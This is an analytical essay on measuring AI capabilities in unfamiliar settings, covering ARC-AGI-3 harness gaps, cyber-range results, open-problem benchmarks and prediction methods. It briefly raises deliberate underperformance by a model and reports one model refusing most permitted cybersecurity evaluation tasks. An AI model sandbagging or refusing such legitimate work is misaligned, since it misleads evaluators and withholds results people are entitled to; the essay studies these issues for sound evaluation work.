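Definitions can also affect which cases are collected. Langan Riekhof and Lin count a surprise as strategic only if it is disruptive enough to require a major response. That is sensible for a government deciding what to prepare for, but a collection built on this definition will leave out underestimates that did little harm. It will also miss many overestimates, because an opponent who turns out to be weak usually requires no major response. Overestimates may instead lead to years of unnecessary spending, with no single event for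 historians to investigate.

A historian could better estimate how often judgements of opponents are wrong by taking every statement about an opponent's abilities in a complete series of intelligence estimates. They could write down the range of abilities each statement allowed and check it against the opponent's archives. The checkable statements would still not be a random sample, but the historian would have chosen them without knowing which were wrong. Evaluators can do the same for AI more easily, by recording all their predictions before a test.

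### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The comparison works best where people treat the failure of one method as a limit on the system, as Meta did when it judged GPT-4 Turbo from its scores with a bare prompt. It also applies directly to people who misuse a model, since they are human adversaries and can choose a harness, a prompt or further training that the evaluators didn't try.

Enigma is a better parallel for safeguards than for capabilities, because the Germans were assessing the strength of their own defence. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes defences for machine-learning models that passed their designers' tests but then failed against attackers who adapted to them.

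AI evaluators can also run experiments that the planners of 1941 could not. The US Navy had no way to test Japan's newest torpedoes in Pearl Harbor, but an evaluator can run the same model hundreds of times from the same starting point and change one condition at a time.

Access of this kind isn't enough on its own. The Germans owned Enigma and could test it as often as they liked, but they still wrongly concluded that it was secure because they had the wrong attack in mind. Repeating a test hundreds of times reduces the effect of luck, but every run leaves out the same tools and methods. To benefit fully from access, evaluators have to vary the methods as well, preferably with help from people who didn't design the original test and gain nothing from a reassuring result.

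Both evaluators and attackers benefit from being able to copy a model. Evaluators can give copies to several independent teams, or train one copy further to find out what it could become, without changing the original. But if a company publishes a model or someone steals it, attackers can experiment in private for as long as they want. The Polish analysts gained a similar advantage when they built their own Enigma machines. A method that works on one copy of a model will usually work on all identical copies, whereas an army that finds a weakness in one enemy base may not find it in the next.

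Japan's torpedoes also show how a correct result can go out of date. A test in July 1941 would have supported the American view of Pearl Harbor, but the same test in November would have refuted it. An AI system can also change when someone adds a tool or trains it further, even if it keeps the same name. Unlike the US Navy, a developer normally knows when its own system has changed and can test it again, but it knows much less about changes that outsiders make to a published model.

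The comparison is weakest when it comes to aims. Japan, Egypt and Hamas chose their methods to defeat a particular opponent, and they hid their preparations. A model may have no such aim, and would then have no reason to hide an ability or wait until its evaluators are least prepared. In that case, a test of the model is more trustworthy than a spy's observations of an enemy's military exercise. A model that deliberately underperforms would be an exception, and evaluators can't assume that no model does this.

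A system with no hostile aim can still reach an outcome that its evaluators didn't foresee, as happened with the unintended crashes in CyberSecEval 2. How often people use the system also matters. Suppose one ordinary task in 10,000 leads a model to a harmful action that nobody tested for. A trial of 1,000 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while ten million tasks after release would produce it about 1,000 times. Wide use would therefore trigger the harmful action even if no adversary searched for a way to cause it.

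## How can a test measure competence in unfamiliar settings?

Evaluators can't wait until a system has done ten million real tasks to learn how it handles unfamiliar situations, so they try to create such situations before release. No test is new in every respect, and what evaluators can conclude from a good score depends on which part the test changes.

| Design | What is new | What stays familiar |
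|---|---|---|
| Structural splits | Combinations of known parts, or the place the data come from | The rules and the goal |
| Games without instructions | The rules, the environment and the goal | Basic ideas such as objects and gravity |
| Simulated computer networks | The particular network | The goal and most of the methods |
| Unsolved problems | The questions, which nobody has answered | The rules of proof and the goal |

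### Holding back part of the data

Machine-learning researchers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. The test questions are new, but they omit the same kinds of cases as the training data. In a structural split, researchers instead hold back a whole category, such as every example above a certain length or from a certain place.

SCAN, a 2018 dataset by Lake and Baroni, pairs simple commands with the actions that carry them out. Neural networks of the time did very well on randomly selected test commands, but badly when the test required longer sequences than those in training or used a familiar verb in a new combination. A network could learn "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" and still fail at "jump twice". WILDS, a 2021 collection by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, applied the same idea to real data. In one task, a system learns to recognise tumours in images from some hospitals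 and then has to recognise them in images from another.

Researchers can be sure that the test is new to the system because they control the training data. A system that passes must have learned something that holds beyond the hospitals it trained on. But the result is little evidence of how the system would perform at a hospital with a kind of scanner that none of the training or test hospitals had.

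Such a test also becomes less reliable the more researchers use it to choose between versions of a system. Suppose they try 20 equally good versions on the held-back hospital, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be nearly 4 points above that version's true performance.

Structural splits are hard to apply to large language models because outsiders can't tell what was missing from the training data. Testers who want tasks that are new to the model usually have to create them.

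### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't matter. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how the benchmark's designers tried to make its games new. They avoided similarities to existing games and left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go". They also checked whether a single program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

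ARC Prize published only 25 of the games. It uses 55 semi-private ones to test commercial models and reserves another 55 for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly rely on mechanics that the public ones lack. ARC Prize learned from its earlier grid puzzles that keeping the test questions secret wasn't enough, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles to train on. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it, which suggests that its training data contained many such puzzles.

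The strongest models are never tested on the best-protected games. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), competition entries run offline on one graphics processor for nine hours, which rules out models that companies offer only over the internet. *Schema* (2026) notes that most academics have access only to the public games.

### The human baseline and the score

ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game without instructions, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how ARC Prize selected them, and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

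For each level, the baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level in a actions scores

(h / a)²

so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The square penalises models that try moves blindly until something works. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, where it would score only 4%. A model can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, but its score for a game can't exceed the share allotted to the levels it completed.

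Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A model that completes only the first three levels, as efficiently as the baseline, scores 6/15, or 40%. If it uses twice as many actions on each of those levels, it scores 10%. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, using twice as many actions as the baseline, would score 1.7%.

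The best score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to an April revision of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported 0.25% for the same model and 0.37% for the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten players. The models' ranking at launch therefore means little, but all of them made almost no progress.

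Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra may have passed the average person, since OpenAI estimates from the official records that ARC Prize's average human tester would score 48% on the easier public games.

### One model, two scores

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI's staff, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games. When they read some of its attempts, they found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

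OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and anyone can practise on the public games. But ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises long records, using features OpenAI built for its own models.

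| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

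The Provider Adapter gave Astra a better memory but no hints about the games, so the ability to work out their rules must have come from the model. The 99.9% score is therefore the better estimate of what Astra can do on these games. The Standard score is about 37 points lower because of an elicitation gap.

The 62.7% measures how well Astra plays when it has to write down everything it will need later. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because every company's model runs under the same conditions, and because ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should succeed under them. The lower figure would also be a better guide for a business that plans to run Astra through a similarly bare interface.

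Astra's Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, an odd result that supports this reading. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, so this is a guess.

Some harnesses supply part of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, TR87, but the model stayed at 0% on BP35, which also wasn't among the three. The ARC-AGI-3 paper concludes that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. Since the harness did help with one unfamiliar game, the result is better evidence that its benefits were unpredictable than that they don't carry over.

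According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet sensibly accepts general settings that are available to every customer and rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. Companies' settings will differ, which complicates comparisons, but he considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

Many news reports ignored the difference and compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase over Sol's 7.8%.

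### Training for the genre

Developers of newer models could study the public games before training ended, so part of the rise might come from practice at this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's gain to stronger reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes contrary evidence from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

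On one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. Reasoning alone can't easily explain this, because the model had no results to reason from. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzle games, though one bad game could be chance and his test can't identify what training data Anthropic used. GPT-6 Astra also came out after the format became public, so its score may also reflect such training.

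Scores from a model that has practised the genre still have some value, because the model has to work out rules it hasn't seen, and few people come to a puzzle game without having played others. But the practice makes the scores weaker evidence about settings that don't resemble puzzle games. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

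Before the launch, the designers had also expected that an AI might need substantially more actions than a person, even when it solved a game. But with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

### Simulated attacks on a network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, an agent must steal data from a protected internal database. The agent knows the goal and the methods it needs are mostly familiar, but it must navigate a network that exists nowhere else. A good result shows that the agent can connect many different steps and keep track of them.

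AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on a cyber attack with 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

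The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. The other ten steps would therefore take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes for the completed steps. Counting steps made the model look closer to finishing than it was. Later models have completed the whole attack.

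On a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, the most recent of the seven models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of seven steps. A tester who had predicted this from the results on the company network would probably have overestimated it.

A range without active defenders has no people or software to notice an intruder and respond, so an agent can make as many noisy mistakes as its budget allows. Suppose that, on a defended network, each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance that someone would detect the agent and shut it out. An agent that could otherwise complete every step would finish only 19% of the time. Speed would also matter, because an attack that takes days gives defenders more time to react.

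A cyber range can underestimate the risk too. Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks, and a real attacker can try hundreds of them and pursue the weakest. But the builders of a range make sure there is a route to the goal, while a real network may not have one. Testers could measure the effect of defenders by running the same range with and without them and recording how far the agent gets before detection. They would learn more from this than from adding steps to an undefended network.

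### Problems nobody has solved

Open problems can test competence in unfamiliar settings because a model can't memorise an answer that doesn't exist yet. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems on his website about questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He looked for problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

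Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Further attempts suggest that the difference of two successes wasn't luck, though a difference that small easily could be. Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. A model as reliable as Astra would almost certainly have solved both with a single attempt at each.

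Fixing the list in advance also keeps people from reporting only their successes, as they did in earlier claims about AI and mathematics. According to a database described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the real success rate on Erdős problems in January 2026 was 1% to 2%, and most of the successes were on easier problems.

A proof that passes the checks is very strong evidence that the model can solve that problem, but it may not contain a significant new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a known method can solve even a famous problem after a small change that everyone had missed.

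Failures are much harder to interpret. Nobody has a human success rate to compare them with, and a few of the conjectures may be impossible to settle in Lean. A model may also find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean within the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI result. Its ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that someone had to formalise first.

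With larger budgets and different configurations, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 in computation, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many through a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The 3% result was therefore far below the limit of what AI could do with these problems that autumn.

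### Reading the failed attempts

A score of zero looks the same whether the model lacked the ability, refused the task or ran into a fault in the software running the test. Testers can often tell these apart by reading the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did.

AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts in which nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each. One model failed to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those attempts, 95% of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted the refusal as its answer, and it used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused.

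Three other models tried at first and then gave up. They called the task impossible, asked the user for help or wrote long summaries instead of using their tools. AISI also set the reasoning models to high effort, but those from one company hardly used their reasoning mode. The newest models rarely refused or gave up on the tasks AISI checked for this, so the problem may be smaller for them.

If a model refuses some tasks, the tester has to remove the cause of the refusals and run the tasks again, because leaving the refusals out of the score can overstate the model's competence. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks and refuses 30%. It has solved 29% of the tasks it attempted, but if it refuses mainly the hardest ones, it would do worse than that on the tasks it refused.

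The same applies to other suspected faults. AISI's review couldn't show which failures a different prompt or harness would have prevented. OpenAI had stronger evidence for ARC-AGI-3, because its staff found a likely fault by reading the transcripts, changed the settings and saw the score rise.

Successful attempts need checking too. In the FrontierMath Erdős run, the harness measured Astra's spending at the prices of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 continued until they had spent between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a solution that had cost $405, which lowered the count from three to two. But recalculating the costs can't correct for the wrong figures the model saw as it worked. When it had spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 remaining, and it might have worked differently if it had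 known the true limit.

### A practical protocol

A tester should first decide what will be new to the system in the setting where people will use it. For an agent that will get clear assignments in unfamiliar software, a simulated environment is a more relevant test than a game with a hidden goal. People who had no part in developing the system should then write the tasks and keep most of them private. They can look for signs that the format isn't new to the model, such as output that includes a colour code the prompt doesn't mention or gives rules before the first move.

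People should try the same tasks through the same interface, with no more instruction than the model gets. The tester should report both the share of people who succeeded and how efficiently those people worked, because a median that leaves out failures overstates human performance. Testing people needn't cost more than testing the model. ARC Prize estimates that it paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, or roughly $37,000 for 2,893 attempts. Astra's two best runs cost about $45,000 together.

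The tester should run the model with at least two harnesses, a minimal one and the one its developer recommends, and raise the token budget until the score stops rising, as AISI's work on token budgets suggests. The tester should report both results and the cost of each. If the model scores 63% with the minimal harness and 99% with the other, reporting only the 81% average would hide the 36-point difference.

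Next, the tester should read a random sample of failures from each configuration, since striking transcripts are rarely typical, and sort them by apparent cause. If a run failed because of a refusal, a software fault or an exhausted budget, the tester should fix the problem and run the test again. If the model understood the task, had working tools and plenty of budget, and still took a wrong approach, the failure is better evidence that it lacks the ability.

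Finally, testers have to retire tasks that have become public or that developers have used for practice. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), the co-founder of a security company recalls that its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. When a test consists of unsolved problems, solving one leaves the others usable, so Epoch AI can drop those solved before a new model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. Tests that use games or networks need a reserve of unused tasks, because each test run through a company's servers carries a small risk of exposing the tasks in it.

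Even a tester who does all this can sample only settings that a person or procedure can generate. ARC Prize keeps only games that some people can finish, so it would discard a game that only a model could finish. The builders of a cyber range have to know a route to the goal before they can build it in. A mathematical test contains only questions that someone has thought to ask and can state precisely. A program that generates environments at random can surprise its author, but it still draws on the parts and rules the author gave it. Good results across several such designs are evidence that a system will succeed in an unanticipated setting, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability, because the tested settings aren't a random sample of those the system will meet.

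## Can results on unseen tasks be predicted?

Evaluators can predict results on new tasks without a random sample of future settings if they know how those tasks relate to the ones they have tested. Researchers have tried to predict results from the abilities that new tasks demand, earlier models' scores on the same new data, and the overlap between tested and untested settings. Each method can work, but the evaluator must know something about the new setting in advance.

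### Ability profiles

An ability profile describes a model by the level of difficulty it can handle in each of several abilities. In the simplest version, a number a stands for the model's ability and a number d for the task's demand. The chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(a − d)))

where k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get harder. If a = 4 and k = 2, the model has about an 88% chance at demand level 3, 50% at level 4 and 12% at level 5. An ability of 4 is therefore not a ceiling, especially if the model can try a task many times.

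*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to 18 kinds of demand. *Nature* published the Cambridge-led study in April 2026, a year after the preprint. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can answer a question at one level as at the level below.

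GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five of the researchers also rated a sample by hand, and their agreed ratings were close to GPT-4o's (0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement). This shows that people and GPT-4o understood the scales in much the same way, but whether the scales capture what makes a question hard for a model depends on how well they predict results.

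Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its second ability is two levels below what the task demands. Comparing averages would lead us to expect success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25.

Zhou and colleagues measured each ability using only the questions that demanded at least as much of it as of any other ability. They fitted a logistic curve to a model's results on these questions and took its ability to be the level of demand at which it succeeded half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of those questions correctly. If the benchmark had contained many more copies of the hardest questions, the model's score would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

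The estimates are less reliable for the strongest models, some of which have abilities above 5. The benchmarks contained very few questions that hard, and the fitted curve assumes that every model's success falls to zero by level 20. An ability estimate of 6 therefore depends partly on that assumption.

According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the study resolves a long-running debate about whether AI can reason, because the conflicting claims came from tests that demanded different levels of the same abilities. That probably explains some of the conflict, but it can't explain all of it, because some disputed failures came from faulty tests, such as the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*.

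### From a profile to a prediction

A single curve can't combine 18 demands, so Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor is a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the ratings, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. For a new question, GPT-4o rates the demands, and the forest uses those ratings and a nineteenth number, for how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly.

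The team compared this with a small Llama model they had fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. They tested both predictors out of distribution by holding back whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks, from the training data.

Ranking, one of the two qualities measured, is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

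The other is calibration, which means the stated probabilities match how often the model succeeds. If a predictor gives an 80% chance to each of 100 questions and the model answers 70 correctly, the predictor is off by 10 percentage points for that group. The calibration error is the average of these gaps across all groups, weighted by group size. An error of 0.022 means the probabilities were off by 2.2 percentage points on average.

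| Questions | Ranking, demand ratings | Ranking, fine-tuned model | Calibration error, demand ratings | Calibration error, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| Tasks held back | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.022 | 0.075 |
| Whole benchmarks held back | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.037 | 0.121 |

The demand ratings had only a small advantage in ranking but were much better calibrated. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training a forest also took only four seconds, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

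A predictor needs to be well calibrated and to distinguish easy questions from hard ones. One that gave every question the model's average score would be well calibrated on familiar tasks, but its predictions wouldn't show which questions were harder. Pooling results can also hide errors. If a predictor is 20 points too high on one new benchmark and 20 points too low on another, the errors can cancel out, leaving a pooled calibration error close to zero. An evaluator who cares about one setting therefore needs to know the error for similar settings, as well as the average.

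The predictions were weakest for the strongest of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, where evaluators most need them. o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly. Its ranking score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, almost the same as the fine-tuned model's 0.70. For GPT-4o, the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues blame the lack of very hard questions, which left too few failures to learn from. They expect broader benchmarks to make predictions for new tasks as good as those for familiar ones, but they haven't tested this.

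The held-back benchmarks also differed less from the other benchmarks than many real settings do. Like the others, they consisted of written questions with an objectively correct answer that a model could grade. The study excluded tasks with long answers or several valid solutions, and included few that require an agent to act and adapt.

If the scores used to train a predictor have an elicitation gap, its predictions will also have one. The ratings describe the question, so they don't change when someone gives the model a debugger. A predictor trained on GPT-4 Turbo's results with Meta's bare prompt could have predicted the model's score on similar tasks perfectly and still have underestimated what the model could do with Naptime.

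### Extensions to agents and jobs

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts whether an agent will complete a particular coding task by treating the agent's ability as the sum of the model's ability and the harness's. In the simple curve with k = 1, a harness that adds 1 to ability raises a 50% chance of success to 73% and a 5% chance to 13%, whichever model uses it. An evaluator could then measure a harness's effect with one model and use that to estimate its effect with another.

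This method probably works best for general harnesses. The Duke harness for ARC-AGI-3 helped greatly with one unfamiliar game and not at all with another, which looks more like a good fit with one game than a general gain in ability. The method also can't yet predict results for a completely new model or harness, because it needs some results from each to estimate its ability.

*PACE* (2026) examines whether a selection of cheap, single-answer questions can stand in for expensive agent tests. It argues that repairing software requires planning, writing code and checking it, and that cheaper tests already measure these abilities. This is reasonable, but it leaves out whatever an agent needs to combine those abilities over a long task. The experiments on combining mathematical skills suggest that combining abilities can be a separate skill that models have to practise.

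*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) asks experts in a field how important each ability is for a job task, then weights the model's ability profile accordingly. The resulting score helps a company compare models, but it doesn't estimate a model's chance of success. Because the experts rate how important each ability is but not what level of it the task requires, a model can score well and still fall short on an essential ability.

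Researchers have also tried to tie the demand levels to human performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) defines a question's level as −log(p), where p is the share of the world's population that could answer it. In base 10, a question that one person in 1,000 could answer is at level 3. To estimate p, researchers use a language model to adjust results from the groups they tested. Better levels would make profiles easier to interpret, but they might not improve predictions much. A random forest uses only whether a demand is above or below some value, so renumbering the levels in the same order would barely affect it.

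### The accuracy line

A simpler method ignores the content of the tasks and compares overall scores. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested many image-recognition models on familiar data and on data that differed from it systematically, including satellite images and pictures from camera traps. Models that did better on the familiar data usually did better on the new data too, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

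To fit such a line, a researcher plots each model as a point, with its accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on new data on the vertical axis. The best line minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Researchers often rescale the accuracies first, because a straight line in percentages can run past 100%.

Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on familiar photographs, and 50%, 62% and 74% on new ones. The line through these points is

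new accuracy = 1.2 × familiar accuracy − 34

so a fourth model that scores 95% on the familiar photographs should score about 80% on the new ones. An evaluator who expected no loss would guess 15 points too high. One who had seen only the weakest model lose 20 points, and expected the same loss again, would guess 75%, which is 5 points too low. When the line is steeper than 1, better models lose less in the move to new data, and anyone who assumes a constant loss will underestimate them.

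A strong correlation therefore doesn't mean that models transfer well. The scores of the camera-trap network that did badly on new collections could lie exactly on a line with those of similar networks, if their scores fell by similar amounts.

Miller and colleagues also found cases where the relationship was weaker, such as with some artificially altered images and when recognising tumours in images from a new hospital. Shortcuts can weaken the relationship. Suppose two networks both identify 90% of the animals at familiar sites, one by the animals' shapes and the other partly by the scenery. The second will do much worse at a new site, but we couldn't predict this from their equal scores at the familiar sites.

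Later results for language models are also mixed. *PACE* cites studies in which combined scores on ordinary benchmarks predicted how highly people would rate models' answers. But Zhou and colleagues warn that an average score on one mathematics benchmark is a poor predictor of scores even on other mathematics benchmarks. Further training can also raise one score and lower another, as when training Qwen on mathematics raised its mathematics score but lowered its score on tool use.

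The line has a more basic limitation for unanticipated settings, because drawing it requires labelled data from the new setting and several models' results on that data. Anyone with the data could usually test the latest model directly. The line is more useful for forecasting how a future model will do in a setting that evaluators already know.

### How many tests cover many settings?

A company may want to release one model to hospitals, law firms and schools, and to know its error rate in each. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, calculated how many tests this takes. They describe each of the m settings as a probability distribution p over tasks, and call the collection P. The evaluator wants a probability of at least 1 − δ that the estimates for all m settings are within ε of the true error rates.

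An evaluator can count one test towards several settings if they overlap, but has to test each setting separately if they have nothing in common. To reuse tests, the evaluator draws tasks from a common pool and weights each result by p/q, where p is how often the task occurs in the setting and q is how often it occurs in the pool.

Suppose one office's work is 80% coding and 20% writing, and another's is the reverse. An evaluator can estimate a model's success rate for both offices from one set of tests with equal numbers of coding and writing tasks. Suppose the model succeeds at 90% of the coding tasks and 50% of the writing tasks. Giving each coding result a weight of 1.6 and each writing result a weight of 0.4 produces an estimate of 82% for the first office. Swapping the weights produces an estimate of 58% for the second.

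This gets expensive when a task is common in a setting but rare in the pool, because a few results then carry very large weights. Wu and colleagues measure the mismatch between a setting and the pool with

χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) × (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²

where the sum runs over all tasks z. It is zero when the pool matches the setting exactly. V(P) is the worst mismatch for any setting, when the evaluator has chosen the pool that makes this worst mismatch as small as possible:

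V(P) = min over q of [max over p in P of χ²(p‖q)]

For the two offices, an equal mix is the best pool and V(P) is 0.36. Wu and colleagues prove that a sufficient number of tests is of the order of

(1 + V(P)) × log(m/δ) / ε²

V(P) is 0 if all the settings are identical and 9 if there are ten settings with no tasks in common. This difference raises the first factor from 1 to 10, so the evaluator needs ten times as many tests if everything else stays the same. With ten settings, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,100 tests if the settings are identical and 21,000 if they have no tasks in common. The formula leaves out a constant that would make both numbers considerably larger.

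Going from 10 settings to 100 multiplies the number of tests needed by only about 1.4 if V(P) doesn't change, while halving the permitted error multiplies it by four. Adding settings therefore requires relatively few extra tests if they resemble those already in the pool, but adding even one that doesn't requires many more.

Wu and colleagues also prove that an evaluator who draws from a single pool can't avoid the dependence on V(P), as long as no setting gives very rare tasks vastly more weight than the pool does. They leave open whether that condition is necessary.

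For unanticipated settings, the important assumption is that the evaluator knows every setting in P when choosing the pool. If a new setting contains tasks that the pool never produces, no weighting can make up for the missing results.

### When no practical number of tests is enough

The bound concerns average error rates, not stronger claims, such as that a model always adds correctly or never reveals a password. Wu and colleagues show that tests alone generally can't establish these stronger claims, because a model can make all its errors on a small group of tasks that nobody tried.

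Suppose a model can receive about a trillion different inputs (2⁴⁰) and fails on 1,001 consecutive ones, starting at a random place. A tester who runs 270 million tests has at most a 25% chance of finding a failure. If every test passes, the tester can't tell this model from a perfect one. Wu and colleagues' proof uses simple logic circuits, so even a simple system can have errors that are this hard to find. They expect similar limits for neural networks but haven't proved them.

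Bhatia's 15-puzzle solver is a real system with this kind of weakness, because the nearly finished puzzles it failed to solve almost never appear in a random sample.

The argument also works with success and failure exchanged. A model that fails every test may still succeed on a small group of untested tasks. These successes would make little difference to a company that wants to use the model for ordinary work, since the average success rate would still be close to zero. But they would matter to an evaluator who has to show that the model can't carry out an attack, because an attacker can search for the few inputs that work.

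Evaluators can avoid this limit if they know more about how a system works. Wu and colleagues give the example of a parity function, which checks whether a chosen set of digits contains an odd number of ones. An incorrect parity function differs from the right one on exactly half of inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the error only about once in a million. Nobody has shown that language models' errors are spread this widely across inputs.

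### Do the predictions run high or low?

Ability profiles, accuracy lines and weighted tests all require new tasks to resemble tested ones in some measured respect. For a profile, the new task's demands must fall within the range the predictor has learned from. For an accuracy line, earlier models must have been tested on the same new data. For weighted tests, the pool must contain the new setting's tasks. If a condition isn't met, the prediction could be too low or too high.

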